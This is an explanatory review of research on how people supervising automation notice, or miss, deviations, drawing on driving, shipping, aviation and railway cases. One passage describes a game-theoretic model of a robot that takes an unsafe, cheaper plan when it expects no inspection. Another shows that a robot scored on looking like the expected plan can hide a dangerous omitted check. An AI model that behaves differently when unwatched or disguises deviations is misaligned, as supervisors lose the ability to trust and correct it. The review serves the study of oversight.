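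Findings on vigilance also apply less directly to people who review finished work. The signals in these experiments were brief, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one for good. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts them with medical images, which stay on the screen until the reader moves on. A person checking a file that an agent has edited can likewise reread a line if they realise they weren't paying attention to it.

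### Early judgements persist

The psychologist Ellen Langer uses the term "premature cognitive commitment" for a judgement that people form when they first meet something and then keep without rethinking it. A supervisor might watch a system for 10 minutes, conclude that it does its job, and stop questioning whether it does. The supervisor would find it harder to reach that conclusion if the system's performance kept changing.

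The timing in the constancy experiment fits this, because the groups differed from the second block onwards. The difference also persisted after the researchers turned the software off, perhaps because people kept their earlier habits when they no longer had a reason for them.

But people did about as badly with the poorer software, and it is not clear why they would have judged it favourably. People can also miss automation's failures without overrating it, as Onnasch and colleagues' students did. If early judgements matter, they may be more about whether there is anything left to learn by watching the system than about how good it is.

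A fairly simple experiment could test the idea. Two groups would see the same number of failures over an hour, one mostly at the start and the other mostly towards the end, and researchers would then compare how well each group detected further failures. The first group should do better if first impressions persist, and the second should do better if expectations follow recent experience.

### People look without noticing

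These explanations all concern people who look too little, stop concentrating or hesitate to report. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that drivers can keep their eyes on the road and still fail to respond. Their three test-track experiments involved 106 drivers, 76 of whom took part in the comparison relevant here.

In one study, 76 people supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was secretly controlling it. The researchers had told participants that the system could not handle some situations, such as objects in the lane, and that they would have to step in. Reminders appeared whenever participants looked away too much. After half an hour, the car in front suddenly changed lane and revealed either a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable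 car about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed videos of 76 drivers, 21 of whom (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. During the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 kept looking at the road ahead. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and nearly half never began to steer. Nine of the 30 drivers required to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46, so the requirement made little difference.

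Expectations seem to have mattered more. When asked afterwards how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, 46 drivers reported high trust and 26 reported low trust. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, and about 95% of them said they had expected the automation to act, despite what the researchers had told them. Drivers who crashed may have overstated their earlier trust to make sense of what they had done, so Pipkorn and colleagues treat the result as an association. High trust was also not enough to cause a crash, since 25 drivers who reported it avoided the object.

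Tivesten, Victor and Gustavsson found in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* that drivers who looked less at the road during the half-hour before the event, or who responded slowly to reminders, were more likely to crash. Their earlier inattention may have left them with a poor grasp of the situation when they did look.

In this case, whether the car deviated depends on which expectation it is judged against. The drivers' instructions gave them reason to expect that the car would not avoid the object, so by that standard it did not deviate. But 30 minutes of faultless driving suggested that it would avoid the object, and many drivers seem to have relied on that experience instead of the instructions. Longer experience with a consistent system would presumably strengthen this tendency.

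Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on predictive processing, a theory of the brain that *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and Nilsson, 2018) applies to driving. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and reacts to the difference between the prediction and the actual input. A driver who expects the car to brake also expects the obstacle to grow larger in the windscreen for a moment first. The growing image therefore matches the prediction for longer, and the driver reacts later. Pipkorn and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but it fits their finding that drivers with high trust steered later, at a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for drivers with low trust.

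A driving simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), shows a similar gap between looking and acting. People began to brake or steer later when they supervised automation than when they drove themselves. But there was only one significant difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, and according to the study, it may have been due to chance.

### What brain recordings show

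If people notice deviations by comparing what happens with what they expected, researchers might be able to observe that comparison directly. They have tried with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) reviews what EEG shows when people make mistakes. About 80 milliseconds after a wrong response, a negative voltage peaks over the front and middle of the head. A similar signal appears about 250 milliseconds after feedback that is worse than expected. According to one influential theory, such signals reflect a mismatch between the intended response and the actual one. A weaker version also appears after correct responses, which suggests to some researchers that the brain makes the comparison every time, not only when something goes wrong.

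Watching another person or a machine make an error produces brain signals related to those that follow one's own errors. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022), 18 people supervised a simulated aircraft that turned left or right to avoid obstacles. They judged 300 of its decisions over two days, and 40% of the decisions were wrong. Early in the experiment, theta activity (brain waves of 4 to 8 cycles a second) was stronger after the machine's errors than after its correct decisions. By the end, the response to errors had weakened and the difference was no longer significant. Participants also reported becoming more bored and less vigilant during each session.

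Participants still judged about 98% of decisions correctly, with no significant decline. The brain's response to errors can apparently fade while people remain able to recognise them, at least when the task requires a judgement every time. The simulation froze after each decision until the participant clicked "Correct" or "Error", so nobody could miss an error by looking elsewhere or staying silent. Two in every five decisions were errors, so participants also had no reason to think errors unlikely. The experiment did not test what happens to these brain signals when a system fails once in thousands of runs.

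### Watching less can be rational

In 2000, the engineers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure does not prove that someone monitored badly. Someone watching several things has to look away from each of them some of the time, so even a person who times their glances as well as possible will miss some brief failures. To establish complacency, researchers would have to show that people looked less often than an ideal supervisor would.

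The same reasoning applies to checking finished work. A check is worth making only if

p × q × L > k

where p is the probability of a deviation, q is the chance that the check will catch it, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes five minutes of a person's time, worth $2.50, and catches 60% of deviations, each of which would cost $500. If one run in 20 contains a deviation, the check is worth $15 on average and the person should make it. At one run in 200 it is worth $1.50, less than it costs. At one in 5,000 it is worth six cents, and the potential loss would have to exceed about $20,800 before checking paid.

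A sensible supervisor may therefore stop checking as a system becomes more reliable, and will then catch none of its remaining deviations. This is a serious objection to treating every low detection rate as a human failing, but it has limits. The supervisor needs to know p, and someone who never checks cannot find out that it has risen. The person who saves the five minutes may not be the one who bears the loss. Rare failures can also be large, so an estimate of L based on past deviations may be much too low.

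The participants in the constancy experiment do not seem to have made a good trade-off either, since neglecting the gauges did not visibly improve their performance on the other tasks, though it may have saved some effort. The rule also implies that people should watch poor software more closely than good software. The students in Onnasch and colleagues' study did so, but the participants in the constancy experiment apparently did not.

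The calculation changes again if the system's behaviour depends on whether anyone is watching. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) analyses this as a game between a robot and its supervisor. The robot can follow a safe plan that any supervisor would accept, or one that uses fewer resources but that some supervisors would consider unsafe. It is not malicious, but it tries to limit its resource use and does not know exactly what this supervisor requires. The supervisor can inspect the plan, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. If the supervisor always checks, the robot chooses the safe plan, so checking seems unnecessary. But if the supervisor then stops checking, the robot switches to the other plan. Often neither side has a fixed choice that remains best once the other responds.

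Sengupta and colleagues propose inspecting the robot's plans at random, just often enough that the robot loses less by choosing the safe plan. In an invented example, the robot loses 10 units with the safe plan and 6 with the alternative. If the supervisor rejects its plan, it loses 20 instead, and half of all possible supervisors would reject the alternative. A robot that chooses the alternative therefore loses 13 on average when the supervisor inspects the plan. If the supervisor inspects a share s of plans, the average loss from the alternative is 13s + 6(1 − s), which exceeds 10 once s is greater than 4/7. The supervisor can therefore skip about two inspections in five without giving the robot a reason to deviate.

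The answer depends on the robot knowing how often the supervisor checks and adjusting its behaviour accordingly. The software in the gauge experiments would have failed just as often with nobody watching. If a system does adjust, a long run of good behaviour under inspection is poor evidence of how it will behave once inspections stop, and the estimate of p that justified checking less is no longer valid.

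### The dispute over "complacency"

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that it is a folk model, a familiar label used in place of an explanation. An investigator finds that a pilot missed a failure, concludes that the pilot was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason the pilot missed it. This reasoning cannot be disproved, because the only evidence for the cause is the event it is supposed to explain.

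Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of reports to a US aviation safety database, in which 77% of incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. If the analysts inferred both from the same account of what went wrong, the figure is weak evidence that one caused the other.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending three related concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had also attacked: trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that researchers can measure each concept separately from the outcome it is meant to explain, and that many experiments support all three. The same defence works for complacency if researchers measure how often people look at the automation, rather than inferring complacency from what people miss. Onnasch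 and colleagues did this by tracking students' eyes.

Moray and Inagaki's objection still stands, because a record of glances does not show how many were needed. Few experiments have measured both. Until more do, it is safer to use "complacency" to describe too little monitoring than to explain it. Even as a description, the word does not fit the last seconds before the crashes on the Volvo test track, when the drivers were looking straight at the object they were about to hit.

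## Which deviations are hardest to notice?

Even a large deviation can be hard to notice, because people see only what appears on a screen, through a window or in a report. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Massachusetts on 10 June 1995, it was 17 nautical miles from its intended route, but its instruments showed it on course.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship Royal Majesty was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error in the ship's position to a cable that came loose from the GPS antenna about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from an earlier position, the ship's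 speed and its compass heading. This estimate did not allow for wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

Wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship west. It drifted 17 miles in the 33 and a half hours before the grounding, a rate of about half a knot, while travelling at 14 to 19 knots. Its true course therefore differed from the intended one by less than two degrees.

When the receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second, then displayed the codes "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen for the rest of the voyage. The officers read a position from the receiver every hour and plotted it on a chart. They all knew what the codes meant but testified that they had not seen them.

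The autopilot had a much louder alarm, designed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from a position that the autopilot calculated by its own dead reckoning. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same speed and compass data, so the two wrong positions agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. The hourly plots were no better as a check, because the officers took them from the GPS receiver. A separate radio-navigation system on the bridge, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two systems, since the gap should have been obvious.

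The officers also had a clear idea of what a GPS failure looked like. They had often seen the signal degrade for a few minutes, which made the map on the radar screen jump and usually set off the autopilot's alarm. This time the map stayed steady, so the failure looked like normal operation.

The crew had better evidence from outside the ship. Early in the evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles away, but glare from the sunset kept him from checking by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that the radar might not have picked up the buoy. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lanes do not normally see, and then blue and white water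 dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did nothing. A depth alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero.

One accident is not enough to separate the effect of a deviation's resemblance to normal operation from the effect of the system's past reliability. The navigation system had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB also blames poor training, poor design and the second officer's conduct. But the error in the ship's position grew for more than a day while the display showed almost no error, so the size of a deviation and its visibility need to be measured separately.

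### How large an error people react to

People can react within seconds when a change produces visible errors well outside the usual range. Van Ham, Pool and Mulder (2022), in *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error and Error Rate*, tested this with six trained students at Delft University of Technology. Each student used a stick to make a simulated aircraft's nose follow a moving target. At first, holding the stick off centre made the nose rise or fall at a steady speed. Partway through each 95-second run, this changed, and holding the stick off centre made the nose move faster and faster. The students knew that a change might come and pressed a button when they detected it.

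In 96 runs, participants missed only one change and three times pressed the button before anything had changed. The median delay was 6.6 seconds.

Van Ham and colleagues then looked for the error that had prompted each press. To allow for reaction time, they searched the period from 0.6 to 0.3 seconds before the press and took the most unusual value of either the distance from the target or how fast that distance was changing. They divided this value by the standard deviation of the same measure before the change, which shows how much it normally varied. Most detections followed errors of 2 to 6 standard deviations.

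A simple rule that reports a change when either value exceeds 3.9 standard deviations fitted the students' behaviour best. For distance from the target, this limit was about five degrees. With a limit below 2.5 standard deviations, the rule always reported changes too early, because ordinary errors often reached that size. A model from 1969 set the limits so high that it would have missed 93% of the changes.

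The figure of 3.9 comes from six people and one kind of change, so it is not a constant of human perception. It was a compromise between reacting too early, which the rule did in 9.4% of runs, and not reacting at all, which it did in 11.5%. The students themselves missed only 1% of changes. They were controlling the aircraft by hand, so they could feel that their usual movements no longer worked. Someone supervising an autopilot gets no such feedback and would probably take longer to notice a change.

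### Why slow drift could escape notice

The Delft experiment tested only sudden changes, but its result suggests why people might miss slow ones. Suppose a system's output normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and its supervisor reacts to errors of 3.9 units. The supervisor would notice a sudden shift of 5 units immediately. A drift of 0.1 units per run would take 39 runs to reach 3.9 units, even if the supervisor remembered exactly how the system behaved at the start.

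People may instead adjust their idea of normal as they go along. If a supervisor compares each run with the average of the previous n runs, and the output drifts by r units per run, the gap between the current run and the supervisor's expectation settles at

gap = r × (n + 1)/2

With r = 0.1 and n = 20, the gap stays at 1.05 units however far the system drifts, because the supervisor's expectation drifts with it. The gap would exceed 3.9 units only if the system drifted by more than 0.37 units per run. Whether this supervisor can notice the drift therefore depends on its speed and hardly at all on its total size. Random variation would occasionally produce a larger error, but the supervisor could easily dismiss it as a one-off.

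A fixed standard, such as a maximum distance from the planned route, avoids this problem if the measurements are right. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had a 200-metre limit but applied it to a false position.

### Checking a display against the world

The ship's officers could have discovered the error by comparing their display with independent evidence. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, describes a Duke University experiment in which 36 people had to make this kind of comparison while supervising simulated drones. Some of the drones were under GPS spoofing, an attack in which false signals make a receiver report the wrong position. Participants had a map of each drone's reported position and a camera view of the ground below it. When a message warned that a drone might be under attack, they had to decide whether the map and the camera view matched.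 They also had to steer several drones around hazards and count road intersections in the camera images.

The participants recognised 78% of the real attacks. About half the warnings were false, and the participants accepted 16% of those as real. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8, so people could distinguish real attacks from false warnings fairly well, but far from perfectly. They missed more than a fifth of the attacks even though a message had told them which drone to check and the drone had suddenly turned at least 30 degrees off course. The Royal Majesty's officers had no such message, and their ship was less than two degrees off course.

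The researchers recorded 641 comparisons of map and camera.

| What participants compared | Share of comparisons | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks, such as unusual buildings | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Road patterns had the lowest error rate, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Participants also chose what to compare, and may have used roads only where they were distinctive. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) identified two main strategies from the order of participants' actions. They found no significant difference between the strategies in how often participants reached the right decision.

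The similarity of the two places probably matters more. Elfar and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of locations and asked them to rate each pair from very similar to very dissimilar. They then trained a model to predict these ratings from the roads, terrain and landmarks in the two places, and used it to estimate whether an operator would decide correctly. In their model, if s is people's tendency to judge two views as the same place, then

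chance of a correct decision = s, if the drone is where the map shows it
chance of a correct decision = 1 − s, if it is somewhere else

Suppose an attack diverts a drone from one suburb to another with a similar street grid, and s, which in effect measures resemblance, is 0.8. The operator has only a 20% chance of detecting the attack. If the drone ends up over a lake instead and s is 0.05, the chance is 95%, even if the lake is closer to the planned route than the second suburb is. The formula assumes that ratings of paired images also predict the decisions of busy operators.

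### False readings in the cockpit

In Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, 30 student pilots flew three short simulated flights with false navigation readings and no alarms. Unlike the drone operators, they did not know when to check. On one flight, the distance and time to the next point on the route were wrong, and the displayed course led towards the wrong airport. On another, an approach in poor visibility, the displayed speed was too high and the heading led to the wrong runway. On the third, the displayed speed fell to zero shortly after take-off.

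The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. They spent about 71% of their observed viewing time on the group of displays that mainly showed the false readings. All of them seem to have assumed at first that an instrument or radio had failed. They noticed that something was wrong but did not realize that the positioning data were false, so some followed the wrong procedure.

Durieux and colleagues break down response times by experience and not by flight, so their study doesn't show whether gradual deviations are harder to notice than sudden ones. Comparing flights could have shown this, since a slowly changing distance is much less conspicuous than a speed of zero. The study also gives no detection rate, and it has no false-alarm rate because every flight contained false readings. The simulator kept showing the aircraft's true position on a second screen, which made the diversion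 to the wrong airport easier to discover than it might be in a real attack.

The average response time fell from 52 seconds for beginners to 42 seconds for the most experienced students, but the reported significance test (F = 221.90) does not support this difference. The F value matches the result of comparing the numbers used to label the experience levels (1, 2 and 3) with the three average times, which does not test whether experience matters. A separate test did find that more experienced students handled the situations better.

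### Scoring how expected a plan looks

Research on robot planning offers a more general way to measure resemblance. In 2017, Yu Zhang, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed that robots should prefer "explicable" plans, which are plans close to what a human observer expects. Such a robot chooses the plan with the lowest value of

cost + α × distance from the expected plan

where α sets how much the robot gives up to look normal. One simple measure of distance compares the actions in the two plans:

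distance = 1 − (actions in both plans ÷ actions in either plan)

In an invented example, a nurse expects a hospital robot to collect a medicine, check its label, carry it along the corridor, hand it over and record the delivery. The robot evaluates two other plans, one that takes a shortcut through the courtyard instead of the corridor and one that skips the label check.

| Plan | Actions in both plans | Actions in either plan | Distance | Cost |
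|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected plan | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Courtyard shortcut | 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 7 |
| No label check | 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 8 |

The shortcut is harmless but is farther from the expected plan, because it removes an expected action and adds an unexpected one. Skipping the label check could injure a patient, but it only removes an action. The robot takes the shortcut when α is 5, skips the check when α is 8, and follows the expected plan only when α exceeds 10. Raising α, which makes the robot favor expected behavior more strongly, can therefore replace a visible, harmless deviation with a dangerous one that is harder to see.

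Better measures reduce this problem. Kambhampati's group has also compared the states that two plans pass through and how one action makes another possible, and either comparison could give more weight to a missing check. Distance alone does not show what people find odd, so Zhang and colleagues asked people to label each of a robot's actions with the task it seemed to serve. They counted a plan as more explicable if people could label more of its actions. This measure can also miss omissions, because people label only the actions the robot takes.

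A plan can also look normal because it has not yet diverged from the expected one. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa defined "legible" motion as movement that lets an observer work out the robot's goal early. Their score averages, over the whole movement, the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on earlier moments.

For example, a robot might cross a room in 10 steps towards one of two shelves. An observer thinks the shelves equally likely until the robot clearly turns towards one. If the weights fall from 10 for the first step to 1 for the last, a robot that turns at step 9 scores 0.53 and one that turns at step 3 scores 0.83. If the robot that turns at step 3 is heading for the wrong shelf, a supervisor who notices has most of the journey left to stop it.

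Legible motion, which makes a robot's goal clear early, can differ from the motion people expect. If a robot could be heading for either of two shelves, someone who already knows the goal expects a direct path, but a path that curves away from the other shelf can reveal the goal sooner. Dragan and her colleagues found in experiments that legibility and predictability can conflict. A supervisor who knows where the robot should go might therefore find a direct path more normal, yet take longer to notice that it leads to the wrong shelf.

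### Which features matter most?

This table lists the features that make deviations hard to notice, from most to least serious. The order is a judgement, because no experiment has compared them all.

| Feature | Why it makes noticing harder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Locally plausible: everything the supervisor sees fits the expected execution | Looking longer at the same display does not help | Partly tested: people's similarity ratings support it, but the link to detection comes from a model |
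| Unannounced | Nothing tells the supervisor when or where to look | Partly tested: people miss many failures without an alarm when busy, but few when they have nothing else to watch |
| An omission | There is nothing unusual to see, only something missing | Inferred for automation, tested in visual search |
| Gradual | The supervisor's idea of normal may change along with the system | Inferred from an experiment on sudden changes |
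| Small compared with normal variation | The deviation looks like an ordinary fluctuation | Tested, but with six people controlling a system by hand |

Plausible deviations are the hardest to notice because even a supervisor who is paying full attention can miss them. Gradual deviations are easier to notice because a fixed standard and an independent measurement can expose them. Many deviations combine several of these features, including some unexpected autopilot mode changes and silent defects in code.

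The evidence on omissions comes from a different kind of task, visual search. Anne Treisman and Janet Souther showed in 1985 that people quickly find a circle with a line through it among plain circles, but are much slower to find a plain circle among circles with lines. Supervisors must also remember that the missing item should be there. Even when they remember, they can easily explain its absence away, as the Royal Majesty's second officer did when the buoy failed to appear.

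## Do trained professionals notice deviations in real work?

Trained professionals also miss deviations, sometimes while looking directly at the evidence. It is harder to say whether they miss as many as the volunteers in laboratory experiments, who practised for a few hours at most and had little to lose. Airline pilots and railway signallers use the same automation every working day and are held responsible for what goes wrong. Researchers can't introduce faults into an aircraft carrying passengers, so they have to watch people at work, test them in simulators or study accidents.

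### Sixty airline flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports a NASA study in which the airline pilot Ben Berman sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from company procedures he could see, however minor. He studied the airline's manual beforehand, took notes by hand during the flight and wrote a full account straight afterwards. For each deviation he recorded whether either pilot identified it, whether anyone corrected it and whether it had consequences.

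Berman counted 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, ranging from one to 38. Of these, 314 were in operating procedures, such as leaving a switch in the wrong position. Another 194 were in the use of checklists, which pilots normally read aloud to confirm that they have set up the aircraft correctly. The remaining 391 were in monitoring, such as failing to call out an altitude or check a colleague's entry. Crews had many opportunities to deviate on each flight, since one airline's checklists alone contained 197 challenges and responses. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of these opportunities.

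Each pilot is supposed to watch the other, so the study shows how often trained people correct a colleague's departures from a procedure they both know. The monitoring deviations also show how often people neglect to watch when watching is part of their job. Most of the deviations were the crew's own, so the study does not show how often pilots notice that an autopilot has gone wrong.

Crews corrected only 18% of the deviations. The other pilot caught 63% of these, the pilot who had deviated caught 17%, and outsiders such as air traffic controllers caught 19%. The share corrected varied enormously with the type of deviation:

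| Type of deviation | Observed | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the panel that gives the autopilot its targets | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Failure to start a checklist | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Aircraft system set wrongly | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Callout late or omitted | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 | 1% |

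The 18% is not a detection rate, because Berman could not tell from his seat whether a silent pilot had missed a deviation or had decided to let it pass. In earlier simulator studies, pilots' most common reason for not challenging an error was that they had noticed it but thought it too minor to need action. The next most common was that they had not noticed it. Omitted callouts also lower the figure, because there is little left to correct once the aircraft has passed the relevant altitude.

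The measured share of errors caught also depends on what the observer counts. An earlier study of airline flights found that crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study found 63%. Dismukes and Berman think their own figure is lower partly because they recorded even trivial deviations, and partly because simulators do not fully reproduce the pressures of a real flight.

Wrongly set systems are probably the fairest test of whether crews notice deviations, since the wrong setting usually stays in place for them to find. Crews corrected about half of these wrong settings. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a flight on which the first officer forgot to switch the pressurisation system to its flight setting. The crew then went through two checklists that covered the same panel without noticing the mistake. A similar oversight preceded the 2005 crash of a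 Helios Airways Boeing 737, which killed all 121 people on board. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the pressurisation on manual, and the pilots missed it in their preflight procedures and on two checklists.

Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. They found that 89% had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, about 2% led to further errors, and 9% put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed. Pilots who let small deviations pass were therefore usually right that nothing would come of them, but they cannot always tell in advance. One first officer reversed the digits of a heading while the captain was busy taxiing onto the runway. Neither pilot noticed, so Berman spoke up to reduce the risk of a conflict with other traffic.

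Rank also made a difference. Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations made by first officers at the controls, while first officers caught 12.1% of those made by captains. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about more of them. Reluctance to speak seems more likely, because in simulator studies first officers tended to hint at an error where captains gave a command. They were also less likely to challenge an error when that would embarrass the captain.

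The most common monitoring deviation was also the one most like the complacency seen in the laboratory. All three airlines required the monitoring pilot to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, which is about when an automatic chime sounds. On 137 occasions, or about a third of the time by Dismukes and Berman's estimate, the pilot omitted the call or made it only after the chime. They suspect pilots had come to rely on the chime because it hardly ever fails. However, the chime may not sound if the crew has set up the automation incorrectly, which is when an independent call would be most useful. Pilots are also busy during climbs and descents, and some may have sensibly put a radio message first.

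On another 67 occasions, pilots did not monitor the aircraft's state or position. Berman saw many of them looking elsewhere as the aircraft began to turn or level off, most often with the autopilot in control. He judged this by the direction of their heads, so he could not tell whether a pilot facing the instruments was paying attention to them.

### Autopilot modes and automation surprise

A pilot supervising a modern autopilot has to know which mode it is in. One mode holds the present altitude, for instance, and another follows a programmed descent. Pilots select some modes, but the autopilot also changes mode on its own when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude or position. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active.

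Mode awareness is a pilot's knowledge of what the automation is doing in its current mode and what it will do next. A pilot who lacks it may be surprised by what the aircraft does or fails to do, which researchers call an automation surprise. Even a fully reliable autopilot can depart from what the pilot expects, because it may be correctly following instructions other than the ones the pilot thinks it has.

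AeroSafety World (2010), a Flight Safety Foundation magazine, gives a typical example from a survey of pilots at a US airline. Air traffic control assigns a different runway late in the flight, and the pilots reprogram the flight computer but do not notice that the descent mode has changed.

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested the mode awareness of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator study published in 2007. The pilots flew for an hour while a camera system tracked their eyes. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a set of slides evidently about the same study, describes a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with real airline checklists and messages from air traffic control. The researchers arranged a runway change and several altitude changes that made pilots reset the automation. They also falsified the mode labels at certain moments to see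 whether the pilots would notice.

The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the labels that showed which mode the automation was in. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active and often missed automatic mode changes, and looking at the labels did not solve the problem.

*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes a test in which researchers put the autopilot into a mode labelled VNAV ALT during the cruise. In this mode, the aircraft stays at its current altitude when it should start to descend. To descend on schedule, it has to be in VNAV PTH. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure it was in the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing about it. The four successful pilots probably looked at the label too,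 in which case fewer than a third of the 13 who looked at it acted. Many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why it had happened.

Mumaw and Billman suggest that these pilots either did not notice which VNAV mode was showing or did not know what it would make the aircraft do. The two labels differ by only three letters, so someone expecting one could easily misread the other. The researchers also tested what pilots knew about the modes and found gaps that contributed to the failures. A pilot who reads "VNAV ALT" correctly but doesn't know that it prevents the descent has no reason to find the label surprising. By contrast, the drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track could see the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it.

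The study included 20 pilots, too few to give a precise detection rate. The pilot in the second seat was acting for the experimenters. In a normal cockpit, the second pilot might have spotted the wrong mode.

Pilots can also miss a warning light. *Monitoring Matters* (2013), the British Civil Aviation Authority's guide to monitoring for pilots, describes a Boeing 737 approaching Bournemouth in 2007. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, disconnected after reducing the engines to idle. A red light flashed for about a minute, but neither pilot responded. The aircraft was supposed to be slowing to land, so its falling speed looked normal at first. By the time the captain noticed, the aircraft was 10 knots below the selected speed. He abandoned the landing, but the aircraft pitched up steeply and stalled. The crew regained control and landed safely on a second approach.

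### Railway signallers and their software

Understanding the automation also mattered in a study of British railway signallers, who supervise software called Automatic Route Setting. The software sets the points and signals for each train according to the timetable, and decides which train goes first when some are late. It does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience. They can set a route themselves before the software does, or block the software from part of the track.

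Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of the software, in four control centres. A researcher recorded what the signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes, then asked him to rate 19 statements about the software. Three of the men happened to be observed twice, so there were 24 sessions.

On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring and 9% intervening. For another 22% they were not working on signalling, for example chatting or making tea, but none of them left his workstation for as long as three minutes. Monitoring ranged from 16% to 73% of the session across signallers, even though those at the same workstation had nearly identical traffic. Signallers seemed to adjust how closely they watched, sitting up when they expected to intervene and leaning back when they did not.

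Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who intervened most with those who intervened least. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more. The groups differed on only one statement about its reliability and competence, "I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to". Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability when professionals use safety-critical systems.

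This is weaker evidence against the importance of reliability than it seems. All the signallers used the same type of software and agreed that it performed well in normal conditions. Because they had experienced much the same reliability, it could hardly explain the differences between them. To find out how much reliability matters, researchers would need to compare software that fails at different rates, as the laboratory experiments did.

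The groups were also small, with eight signallers in the low-intervention group and five in the high-intervention group. The researchers tested 19 statements against each of three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences on average. They found nine, which suggests that at least some are real, but any single one could still be due to chance.

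The study also did not measure whether signallers noticed the software's mistakes. Nobody planted errors, so a signaller who seldom intervened might have correctly judged that the software needed no help, or might have missed its poor decisions. Signallers who spent more time on other things were more likely to find the software easy to understand, and to assume it was right when they were unsure. Understanding a system may help people see when something is wrong, but people who feel they understand it may also watch it less.

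### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

These studies don't show whether the patterns found in laboratories hold for professionals. Researchers have debated that question most directly in the case of nuclear power. Their debate is about how much of a job people hand over to automation, not how reliable or constant the automation is. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that as automation took over more of a task, people generally performed better and had less work while it functioned, but coped worse when it failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the bigger trees are, the harder they fall.

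Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the trade-off would appear in complex professional work. They tested it with trained operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room and did not find it. In an article published online in 2019, they argued that designers of such systems should not take the laboratory results for granted.

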